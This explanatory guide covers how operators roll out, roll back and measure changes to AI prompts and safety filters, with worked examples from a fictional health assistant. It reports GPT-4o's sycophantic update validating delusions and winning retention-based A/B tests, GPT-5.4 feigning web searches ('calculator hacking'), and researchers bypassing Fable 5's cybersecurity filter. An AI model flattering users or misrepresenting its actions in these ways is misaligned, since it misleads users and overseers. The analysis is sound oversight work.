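In a gradual release, the deployment tool gives the new prompt to a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, and then to 10%, 50% and everyone. It should assign people rather than single requests, so that nobody's conversation switches prompts halfway through. At each stage the operator compares the two groups over the same days. Comparing this week with last week would mix the effect of the prompt with that of a holiday or a news story. (An operator can also keep a small holdout on the old prompt after the release.)

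The operator has to wait at each stage for slow or rare problems to appear. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update the day after starting, before the sycophancy had become clear. A one-day release limits the damage only if the fault appears within that day.

If a fault occurs in one conversation out of *N*, the operator needs about 3*N* conversations for a 95% chance of at least one case. For a fault that affects 1 conversation in 10,000, that is about 30,000 conversations. If the fictional health assistant has 100,000 conversations a week and 10% of them use the new prompt, the operator must wait at least three weeks. Even then, the operator will learn of the fault only if a user reports it or an automated check recognises it. Replaying old conversations before release can shorten the wait, since the operator can run 30,000 of them much faster.

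### A rollback trigger set in advance

A rollback trigger specifies which result will make the operator restore the old prompt, and who will restore it. The operator should set the trigger before release, because afterwards the people who worked on the change will be tempted to wait for more data. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The update was supposed to improve the length of the model's answers, so monitoring only length would have missed the problem.

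The right trigger depends on the harm. For the health assistant, one confirmed dangerous dose that the old prompt would not have produced should be enough. A trigger based on complaints or low ratings needs a wider margin because repeated checks, like tracking many measures, raise the risk of a false alarm. If each daily check has an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over two weeks is about 51%. Lowering the daily risk to 0.3% reduces this chance to about 4% but makes the trigger slower to respond to a real decline.

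OpenAI had good reason to edit GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling back the model update, because the edit reduced much of the harm before the slower rollback took effect. When the prompt caused the problem, restoring the old one is usually as quick as writing a correction. It is also safer, because the operator already knows how the model behaves with the old prompt.

Someone should then check that the rollback worked. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the length limits. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which do not appear in those limits, so these may have been older instructions that Anthropic never meant to remove. An operator can tell whether a rollback is complete by checking that the live configuration version matches the one from before the change.

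## Loosening or tightening a safety filter

The effect of changing a filter's threshold is easier to predict than the effect of adding a line to a prompt, because the filter has already scored past requests. An operator that wants to raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 can look up which of last week's blocked requests would have gone through. Finding out how many of those requests were harmful is harder, and finding out which harmful requests the filter was already letting through is harder still.

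### What a higher threshold gains and loses

Suppose the fictional health assistant has grown to 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a threshold of 0.50, its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 2% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.70 lowers those rates to 90% and 0.5%.

| Requests per day | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
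| Harmful, blocked | 950 | 900 | −50 |
| Harmful, let through | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| Harmless, blocked | 19,980 | 4,995 | −14,985 |
| All blocks | 20,930 | 5,895 | −15,035 |

At 0.50, the filter wrongly blocks only 2% of harmless requests, but fewer than one in twenty of the requests it blocks is harmful. This is because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

Raising the threshold cuts blocks by 72% and doubles the misses. It releases 14,985 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones, or about 300 harmless requests for each extra miss. The change is worth making if

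14,985 × cost of a wrongful block > 50 × cost of a miss

Dividing both sides by 50 and by the cost of a wrongful block gives the break-even point. The operator should loosen the filter if a miss is less than about 300 times as bad as a wrongful block, and leave it alone if a miss is worse than that. For any filter,

break-even ratio = (1 − *p*)(*b*₁ − *b*₂) / [*p*(*c*₁ − *c*₂)]

where *p* is the share of all requests that are harmful, *b* is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks, and *c* is the share of harmful requests that it catches. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the old and new thresholds.

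Nobody can look up how bad a wrongful block or a missed harmful request is, but the ratio of 300 wrongful blocks to each harmful request stopped gives people something definite to argue about. If each blocked user spends five minutes phoning a pharmacist instead, 300 blocks take up 25 hours of people's time. The clinical safety lead can then ask whether letting one more harmful request reach the main model is worse than that. The main model may refuse the request anyway, and if it refuses four out of five, each harmful answer prevented corresponds to 1,500 wrongful blocks, or 125 hours. However, some blocked users will guess the dose instead of phoning anyone.

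A wrongful block does less harm when a fallback model answers the user than when the system refuses, so a fallback justifies a stricter filter. Anthropic used this reasoning when it launched Claude Fable 5, arguing that an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than no answer.

The figure of 300 is an average over the whole move from 0.50 to 0.70, and part of that move may do more harm than good. Suppose that at 0.60 the filter catches 94% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 then releases 9,990 harmless requests for 10 extra misses, or 999 per miss. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.70 releases another 4,995 for 40 extra misses, or about 125 per miss. An operator who thinks a miss is 200 times as bad as a wrongful block would approve the full move based on the average, but should stop at 0.60.

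The ratio also depends heavily on *p*, which the operator has to estimate. The same move would release about 3,000 harmless requests for each extra miss if 100 of the million requests were harmful, but about 30 if 10,000 were. The change record for the smaller assistant implied a ratio of 59 when its author made the prediction and 39 at the review, so an operator should check that it would make the same decision if its ratio were wrong by that much.

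### How retraining can reduce both errors

If a harmless question about ibuprofen scores 0.80 and a request for a lethal dose scores 0.60, no threshold will allow the first and block the second. To retrain the filter, staff write clearer rules about what counts as harmful and collect examples of harmful and harmless requests, including ones the old filter got wrong.

Suppose the retrained filter catches 96% of harmful requests and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. It lets 40 harmful requests through instead of the original 50, and blocks 3,996 harmless ones instead of 19,980. Total blocks fall from 20,930 to 4,956, or by 76%. Raising the old filter's threshold cut blocks by 72%, but it doubled the number of harmful requests let through instead of reducing it by a fifth. Someone who saw only the number of blocks could hardly tell the two changes apart.

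The operator has to choose a new threshold for the retrained filter, because retraining changes what a score of 0.70 means. The operator should also look for harmful requests that the old filter caught and the new one misses. If the old filter caught 950 harmful requests and the new one catches 960, the new one may have caught 40 that the old one missed and missed 30 that the old one caught. The operator can find such losses by running both filters on the same requests and labelling a sample of those on which they disagree, without anyone having to read the rest.

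An operator can also change its rules about which requests the filter should block. If it decides to let the health assistant answer questions about maximum doses, the filter will block fewer requests, and many blocks that used to count as correct will count as errors. The filter may still be no better at telling requests apart. The change record should therefore state whether staff moved the threshold, retrained the filter or changed the rules.

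### Finding the harmful requests that got through

People with harmless questions complain when a safety filter blocks them, but people who get a harmful answer they wanted have no reason to report it. An operator that relies only on complaints will therefore keep loosening its filter.

Wrongful blocks are also easy to find in the logs. At a threshold of 0.70, about 85 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless, so reviewers can estimate their number in an afternoon of reading. The 100 harmful requests that the filter missed are among the 994,105 it let through. If reviewers label 3,000 of these at random, they will find 0.3 harmful ones on average, and about three times out of four they will find none.

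Finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 requests is weak evidence of safety, because it can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 1 in 1,000. That rate would mean almost 1,000 misses a day, ten times the actual number. To find even ten misses by sampling, reviewers would have to label about 100,000 requests, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at one a minute.

Sampling by score is far more efficient. Raising the threshold releases only the 15,035 requests that score between 0.50 and 0.70, of which 50 are harmful. Labelling 3,000 requests from this band finds about ten harmful ones, which implies about 50 in the whole band, with a plausible range of roughly 24 to 92. That is precise enough for the break-even calculation. The operator can do this labelling while the filter is still blocking the requests. It should sample again after raising the threshold, since people may ask different questions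 once they learn what gets through.

The band sample measures only the extra misses. To estimate all of them, the operator can divide the unblocked requests into several bands and label some from each:

estimated misses = sum over bands of (requests in band × harmful found / requests labelled)

Most of the labelling effort should go to the bands just below the threshold, where harmful requests are most common. A second reviewer should check every request that the first marks as harmful, because false alarms can outnumber real misses. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless requests as harmful, a sample of 3,000 from the released band will contain about 30 false alarms and ten real misses.

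None of this helps much with a harmful request that the filter scores at 0.02. Catching one requires a second detector that works differently. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It reports whether the request may have been harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether it refused. On Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

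Applied to the health assistant's 994,105 unblocked requests, a detector that good would flag 78 of the 100 misses and about 9,940 harmless requests. Labelling 3,000 of the flagged requests would find about 23 misses, compared with 0.3 in a random sample of 3,000 unblocked requests. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because requests that one detector misses are likely to be hard for another to catch. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for kinds of misuse that both miss.

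All these methods require the operator to keep requests long enough to read them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days to detect new attacks and to find and reduce false positives.

### Claude Fable 5's filters from June to September 2026

Anthropic changed the filters on its Fable models three times in the three months after launch. The table separates the kinds of change and lists what the company published about each error.

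| Date | What changed | Published effect on blocks | Published evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | New, deliberately broad filters | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Results of attack tests, but no rate for live traffic |
| 1 July | Retrained cybersecurity filter | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure | Over 99% of one reported bypass blocked |
| 7 August | New rules and retrained biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A statement that it still "generally" triggers |
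| 1 September | New rules and updated cybersecurity filter, with a new model | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | Top score on a set of harmful examples |

#### A broad filter at launch

Fable 5's launch filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Another safeguard covered AI development work, and at first users were not notified when it acted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, explains that the company prioritized robustness and coverage to release Fable 5 sooner, and left precision for later. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, called this approach "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

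The filter blocks requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls this extra caution a "safety margin", and it has the same effect as a low threshold. In July, Anthropic published four categories of cybersecurity request: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The filter should block the first two. As part of the margin, it also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, many of which Anthropic would prefer to allow. A count of false positives therefore means little unless readers know whether it includes those blocks.

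The broad biology filter fits the break-even rule if a miss is extremely harmful. Anthropic thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so it accepted blocking almost all biology questions for a while. It estimated that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That is a reasonable case for a temporary filter, but the burden fell unevenly. With an average of under 5% of sessions affected, a biologist could still lose Fable 5 in nearly every session while a novelist never noticed the filter. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

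#### A tighter cybersecurity filter in July

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and brought it back on 1 July with a retrained filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

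Retraining can reduce both errors, but here it reduced one and increased the other. The 99% catch rate also covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how many harmful requests of other kinds get through. Anthropic gave no figure for the additional false positives, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many harmless requests the filter blocked for each harmful one it stopped.

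By Anthropic's own account, the ratio may have been poor. In its tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, and it classed the behaviour as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. If so, each miss the new filter prevented would have done little harm. The change presumably also helped get the model back to its users, and a change record should list such a reason openly.

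Users can mistake a filter's false positives for a decline in the model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that many people thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent after its return. An outside benchmarking firm found that the weights had not changed and that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

#### A narrower biology filter in August

The August change to the biology filter was more ambitious. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now handles most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

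An 85% fall in biology fallbacks reduces total fallbacks by less than 85%, because the other filters keep working as before. If biology caused 40% of a product's fallbacks, the total would drop by 34%. A programmer whose work kept setting off the cybersecurity filter would have noticed no improvement.

The 85% figure shows that far fewer people were losing access to Fable 5 over biology questions, but a higher threshold could have produced that drop without the filter getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic's description of the work makes real improvement likely. Its diagram of the change also moves the boundary towards allowing more, so the filter may have become both more accurate and more permissive. The company checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. "Generally" could mean 99.9% or 95%, and for biological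 weapons that difference matters more than the 85% figure.

#### New rules and a new model in September

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was a new model with new weights rather than an override, but its filter changes would have been overrides if Anthropic had made them on the old model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes changed cybersecurity rules that let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often search. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. It still expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, though more than with Opus 5.

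News reports described the improvement differently. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports a 60% fall in the average number of cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session, compared with Fable 5's previous safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* calls it a 60% reduction in false positives. These measures differ because interventions include correct blocks, and some of the fall must come from allowing source-code searches that the old rules prohibited. The percentage also depends on the baseline. If the July filter had raised interventions by half, a 60% fall from that level would be a 40% fall from launch.

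Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* adds that medical and biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. Because Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, this probably repeats the August figure. Anyone who took it for a second 85% cut would conclude that 98% of the original biology fallbacks were gone.

One of the September figures shows how much false positives can lower a model's performance. Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so a difference between them on ordinary tasks comes from the safeguards. paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggering on unrelated tasks. An operator can make the same comparison by running its own test set with the filter on and off.

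The September system card also has the best published evidence on misses. Fable 5.1's filter got a perfect score on a set of harmful cybersecurity examples. This is reassuring about the kinds of request in the set, but the test can't show further improvement, and a perfect score on 300 examples would still be consistent with a true miss rate of 1%. Outside testers tried harder to get past the safeguards. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

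Neither result measures how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use. Anthropic used real traffic for its tests on finding vulnerabilities, but it sampled only requests that its monitoring had already flagged, so the sample excluded any that the monitoring missed.

Anthropic does publish both error rates for a different safeguard, the system prompt on Claude.ai. Without any system prompt or production filters, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful test requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the Claude.ai prompt, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% and refused 0.34% of the benign ones. Readers can weigh the increase in harmless responses against the increase in refusals of benign requests. They could have made the same judgment about the biology filter if the August announcement had given the old and new filters' catch rates on the same set of harmful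 requests, and the size of that set.

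## Measuring whether a change helped

The effect of an override is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. The log contains only the first, so the operator has to estimate the second from a comparison. Comparing with the days just before the override is easiest, but it is usually the most misleading option.

### Why complaints fall after a useless patch

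Suppose complaints about an assistant average 50 a day and vary at random, and the team edits the prompt whenever they pass 65. Even if the edits do nothing, the expected count the day after each one is 50, down at least 24% from the 66 or more that prompted the edit. If people complain independently of one another, the count will pass 65 on about six days a year, and each time there is a more than 98% chance that complaints will fall the next day.

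Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. An extreme count is partly bad luck, and the same bad luck is unlikely to strike twice running. How far the count falls depends on the correlation *r* between one day's count and the next:

expected next count = average + *r* × (today's count − average)

If *r* is 0, as in the example, the expected count returns to 50. If *r* is 0.5, a day with 66 complaints is followed on average by one with 58, still a fall of 12%. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that some regression occurs whenever the correlation is less than perfect.

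Health programmes for people who are often hospitalised face the same problem. *Implementation Science Workshop* warns that the patients who use hospitals most in one year will probably use them less the next, regardless of any intervention. *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of one such programme, for adults with at least two hospital stays in six months. The programme had no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days. The researchers could tell because they compared patients in the programme with the 401, out of 800, who did not receive it.

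An operator can estimate the size of this effect from its own records. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends looking at periods without any intervention, or at a control group. For the assistant, the operator could find past days with more than 65 complaints when nobody changed anything, and check how the number of complaints changed afterward.

The days before and after a change can also differ because the supplier altered the underlying model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 connections to AI models from ten providers every hour for over four months, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. On 14 connections to one provider, Fireworks, it detected nine likely changes, a rate of 2.2 per connection per year. An operator that builds on another company's model could easily credit its own prompt edit with an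 improvement that came from the supplier.

Behaviour also varies while the model stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is the full paper on OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations. It found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from system prompt updates, whose effect the analysis could not separate from other causes.

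### Randomised holdouts

A randomised *holdout* is the strongest comparison. The deployment tool randomly assigns users to the old or new configuration, as in a gradual release, but keeps them there until the test ends. Outside events, including a supplier's changes, affect both groups alike, so the override is the likely cause of any difference larger than chance would explain.

The operator should check that the groups are alike. Before the customer-support tests in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), researchers confirmed that both groups had similar traffic and needed human help about equally often. The same staff then handled difficult cases from both groups.

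Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes such experiments on a tool that suggests code as programmers type. Most ran for at least seven days to reduce day-of-week effects. The team also checked that each group received its intended share of users, since a shortfall suggests a fault in the assignment or the logging. One experiment tested an override that left the model unchanged but kept the program from repeating suggestions users had ignored. Users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions as a result.

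Assigning each conversation, rather than each user, to a version gives more independent data. The tutoring assistant Khanmigo mostly does this, according to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), so a student may get version A in one conversation and version B in the next. This works for a change in formatting but works badly for a change in refusals, because a student refused by one version may not ask the other.

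The formula for comparing two pass rates also gives the size of a holdout test. To tell a bad-answer rate of 2.0% from one of 1.6%, with 5% significance and 80% power:

*n* = 2.80² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.016 × 0.984) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300 conversations per group

This assumes that conversations are independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user has five, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the operator needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many conversations, or about 24,200.

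Users may also try to leave their assigned group. In September 2025, Google compared its standard Gemini model with a version fine-tuned for its own software work. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that nobody was told which model they had, but people with the standard one felt that quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment. The operator should still count such people in their original group. Those who leave are probably the ones the old version served worst, so excluding them would make it look better than it is.

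#### When a holdout is unacceptable

A holdout deliberately leaves some people with the old behaviour. If the fictional health assistant handles a million requests a day, a 10% holdout lasting two weeks covers 1.4 million requests. If the old prompt gives a dangerous dose once in 100,000 requests, the holdout will produce about 14 dangerous answers that the operator had good reason to think the new prompt would prevent.

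When staff know that the old configuration can cause serious harm and have a credible fix, everyone should get the fix. The operator can still randomise between two versions of it, or use one of the weaker methods below. A holdout is reasonable when staff don't know which configuration is better and the worst likely result is minor. When a change loosens a protection, the people who get the new version are at greater risk than the holdout and are the ones who need protecting.

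### Staggered releases

Sometimes an operator can't randomise individual users, for example because colleagues share one workspace. It can instead release the change to one region or product at a time, in random order, and compare those that have it with those still waiting:

effect = (change where released) − (change where still waiting)

Suppose the share of bad answers falls from 2.4% to 1.7% in Ireland after the release, and from 2.2% to 1.9% over the same weeks in five countries without it. The release's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, a reduction of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 percentage points. Looking only at Ireland before and after the release would give an estimate of 0.7 points.

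The method assumes that, without the change, Ireland would have followed the same trend as the other countries. That assumption would fail if Ireland had a measles outbreak or if Irish users passed on tips to friends abroad. The order in which regions get the change should be random, because starting with the worst region would reintroduce regression to the mean.

Thousands of conversations in each country don't make up for having only six countries. If the change does nothing, there is a one in six chance that the country chosen to get it first will have the largest drop. The evidence gets stronger as more countries get the change at different times and show the same drop. Every country eventually gets the fix, but the last may wait for months, so a staggered release is no more suitable than a holdout for an urgent safety fix.

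### Shadow runs

In a *shadow run*, the software sends a copy of each live request to a second configuration and logs its answer without showing it to the user. The software must also stop the second configuration from taking real actions, or a customer may receive two refunds. Both configurations receive the same requests at the same time, which removes most of the noise from the comparison.

This also avoids the ethical problem with holdouts. The operator can deploy a safety fix to everyone and run the old prompt in shadow mode, so staff see the dangerous answers it would have given without exposing users to them.

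*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. If the old and new prompts differ on 900 of 100,000 requests, reviewers can start with those 900. The measure doesn't show which version was right, and it misses any change within a type. If one version gives the correct dose and the other gives ten times as much, the request counts as unchanged because both versions answered.

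*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a problem found by running an automatic check in shadow mode. The check looked for faulty output from an AI agent, and on the first day one of its rules treated star ratings, which are naturally repetitive, as a sign of fabricated text. This would have caused false alarms every day, but the developers fixed the rule before the check could affect anything. The check then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. That is encouraging, but a check that raises false alarms on about one day in nine could also go 26 days without one, and the 26 days provide no evidence that the check would catch a real fault.

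A shadow run can't show whether users would have rated an answer well, misunderstood it or asked a follow-up question, because they never see it. The comparison is sound for a single answer but not for a whole conversation, because the user's next message responds to the answer that was shown.

### Replaying stored requests

*Replay* works like a shadow run but uses stored conversations, so an operator can do it before release. OpenAI uses it to test new models. Each of the two configurations generates a new final answer for every conversation in a random sample, and staff grade both answers. They should choose the grading method before they start, so they can use the same one on live traffic afterwards and check whether the replay predicted the results correctly.

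The method assumes that future requests will resemble the stored ones and that the replay reproduces live conditions. The second assumption caused OpenAI more trouble. OpenAI used its replay to predict how often GPT-5.4 would do "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 in every 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

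An operator can check for this problem by replaying the *current* configuration on its own recent traffic. If the replay gives a bad-answer rate of 0.5% when the live rate is 2.0%, the replay is missing something, perhaps a search tool or the users' stored memories. Comparing the new configuration's replay with the current one's, rather than with live results, also cancels any error that affects both equally.

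For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. But it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay is therefore likely to be more useful to an operator for spotting large shifts than for measuring small ones, and many prompt edits change very little.

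### Interrupted time series

If everyone got the change at once and nobody stored the requests, the operator still has daily counts from before and after. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call an *interrupted time series* arguably the "next best" approach when researchers can't randomise. It projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the later counts depart from it:

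*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*X* + *β*₃*X*(*t* − *t*₀)

Here *Y* is the count on day *t*, the change happens on day *t*₀, and *X* is 0 before the change and 1 after it. *β*₀ is the starting level, *β*₁ the original slope, *β*₂ the jump at the change, and *β*₃ the change in slope. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, stress that researchers should decide in advance whether they expect a jump, a new slope or both. Otherwise they can pick whichever pattern makes the change look effective.

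With only one series, an operator can't separate the effect of the override from the effects of anything else that happened that week. *A comparison of four quasi-experimental methods*, a study of hospital funding in Ireland, warns that the method can overestimate effects when there is no control group. The operator should add a comparison series that is exposed to the same outside events but not to the override. *Impact of legislative reform on coercive measure use*, a study of a Swedish law on coercion in child psychiatry, used young adults in the same region and children in Finland as comparison groups. An operator could similarly use another product in the same country and the same product in another country.

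Suppose the earlier trend predicts 54 complaints a day about medicine answers, and after the change there are 41. Complaints about everything else are also 10% below their trend. The adjusted prediction is then 54 × 0.9, or about 49, so the estimated effect of the override is a fall of about 8 complaints a day instead of 13. If no single comparison series fits, the operator can use a weighted average of several, as *De-implementation of healthcare interventions post-COVID-19* did with medical procedures that a change in guidance did not cover.

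*Design, implementation, and evaluation of a knowledge translation intervention*, a Canadian plan for evaluating an organ donation programme, calls the design immune to regression to the mean. That claim is too strong when a change follows a bad day. One day of 66 complaints raises a 60-day average of 50 by 0.3 but a 7-day average by 2.3, so the method needs a long baseline. Daily counts also tend to resemble those of the day before. If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5, 60 days provide only about as much information about the average as 20 independent days.

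Long baselines are hard to find. An operator that makes 30 changes a year interrupts the series about every 12 days, so this method is a last resort for most prompt edits.

### When users change what they ask

Replay and a live holdout can give different results even when both are done well, because users adapt to the system they are using. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator. People using the newer DALL-E 3 got closer than those using DALL-E 2. When the researchers replayed the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, about half of the improvement appeared. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the newer model.

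The experiment also tested something much like an override. By default, DALL-E 3 used a language model to silently rewrite each prompt. The rewriting was meant to improve the pictures, but it removed 58% of the newer model's advantage for people trying to match a particular image. The experiment ran in December 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

A better system can look worse when users adapt to it. In an example from Hannah Li's *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), 100 people per model ask for a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but model B's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to try something harder next.

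| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests that are routine | 80 | 10 |
| Second requests that are difficult | 10 | 80 |
| Success on second requests | 83% | 72% |

Model B is at least as good as model A at everything, yet its success rate on second requests is 11 points lower. With model A's mix of requests, it would have succeeded 88% of the time, about 4 points more than model A. The harder mix it received lowered that rate by nearly 16 points. An operator that looked only at the overall rate in a live test would reject the better model.

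Conversely, a prompt that discourages people from asking hard questions will raise the success rate without improving any answers. Operators should therefore report the success rate for each type of request and how common each type was. Hannah Li also points out that people may have learned under the old version not to ask for things the new one does well. For example, after an operator loosens a filter, users who had stopped asking about doses may take weeks to try again.

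### Overlapping changes

Operators rarely change only one thing at a time. For example, two of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 overlapped, which made it harder to tell their effects apart. Operators can separate the effects by randomising each change independently. With two changes, a quarter of users get neither, a quarter get both, and a quarter get each one alone. The operator can then use data from all the users to estimate each effect, and can check whether the combination does something that neither change does alone. If two changes might clash, the operator can test them on separate groups of users, as Khan Academy does with Khanmigo.

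Adding up results from successive tests is less reliable than measuring their combined effect directly. The Copilot team declined to combine the results of its two phases because the phases had used different comparison versions, periods and users. An operator could measure the combined effect by keeping 1% of users on the configuration from the start of the quarter, while still giving them safety fixes.

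### Measures that reward the wrong thing

A well-run holdout can still favour a harmful change if it measures the wrong outcome. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, an article in The Decoder citing The New York Times, reports that a version of the April 2025 GPT-4o update known internally as "HH" won its A/B tests because users came back more often. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, but people return to an assistant that flatters them as well as to one that is useful. The blog post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that repeatedly choosing versions this way will train models to keep people talking even if nobody intends it. This is plausible, though the post doesn't show how strong the effect is.

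The main measure can improve for a bad reason, and one way to catch this is to add guardrail measures that would get worse if it did. Besides counting accepted suggestions, the Copilot team tracked dismissed ones and how much of the accepted code people kept. For a health assistant told to be brief, a guardrail could be the share of answers that leave out a necessary warning.

Offline tests also only approximate how a change affects users. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) proposed a rule for deciding when a gain on such tests justifies releasing a change without a live experiment. Applied to 183 past experiments at the website Upworthy, the rule required a live test in every case, because offline gains predicted real gains so weakly. Those experiments did not involve chatbots, so AI operators may find a closer link, but they have to show it from their own past changes.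 Schultzberg recommends that operators who release some changes on offline evidence alone keep checking the link by running live tests on a few of those changes, chosen at random.

### AI graders and their errors

At one conversation a minute, reading the 34,600 conversations in the holdout example would take about 577 hours, so most operators will use an AI model to grade them. If the grader makes errors at the same rates on both configurations, the effect will usually just look smaller. Suppose the grader catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly marks 1% of good ones as bad. True rates of 2.0% and 1.6% then appear as 2.78% and 2.42%.

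Now suppose the new prompt gives shorter answers, which the grader more often mistakes for incomplete ones. It wrongly marks 1.5% of them, so the new prompt's apparent rate rises to 2.9% and the improvement looks like a decline. Grading more conversations would only make the operator more confident in the wrong result. People should check a random sample of the grader's verdicts from *each* configuration.

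Graders can also change over time. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a fixed set of answers with human grades and having the current grader score them again at regular intervals. The answers never change, so a shift in their scores has to come from the grader. The method correctly identified a change in the grader's model version in all 60 runs. A common rule for raising an alarm, repeating an ordinary significance test with every new observation, gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

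However, *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged grader can drift away from human judgment because the conversations have changed. A fixed set cannot detect this drift, so people have to grade new conversations. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a large online test of AI-written recommendations in which people graded about 300 new items a week. The grader's overall agreement with people stayed acceptable throughout, but the reviewers found kinds of failure that its instructions did not cover.

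Grader drift distorts comparisons over time the most, because a grader that is stricter in May than in April makes April's prompt look better. If the operator still has the old answers, it should grade both sets again with the same grader version, in random order and without showing the grader which configuration produced each answer.

### Harms too rare to count

A test or replay large enough to measure ordinary bad answers may be too small to detect the worst ones. If no dangerous dose appears in 17,300 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 5,800. At a million requests a day, that would be over 170 dangerous answers daily.

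Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this in the estimate, much as operators do when they sample a filter's misses by score. This helps only if staff know which conversations are risky. For the rarest harms, the operator has to rely on adversarial testing and an understanding of the cause, and should not cite an A/B test that found none as evidence that they are gone.

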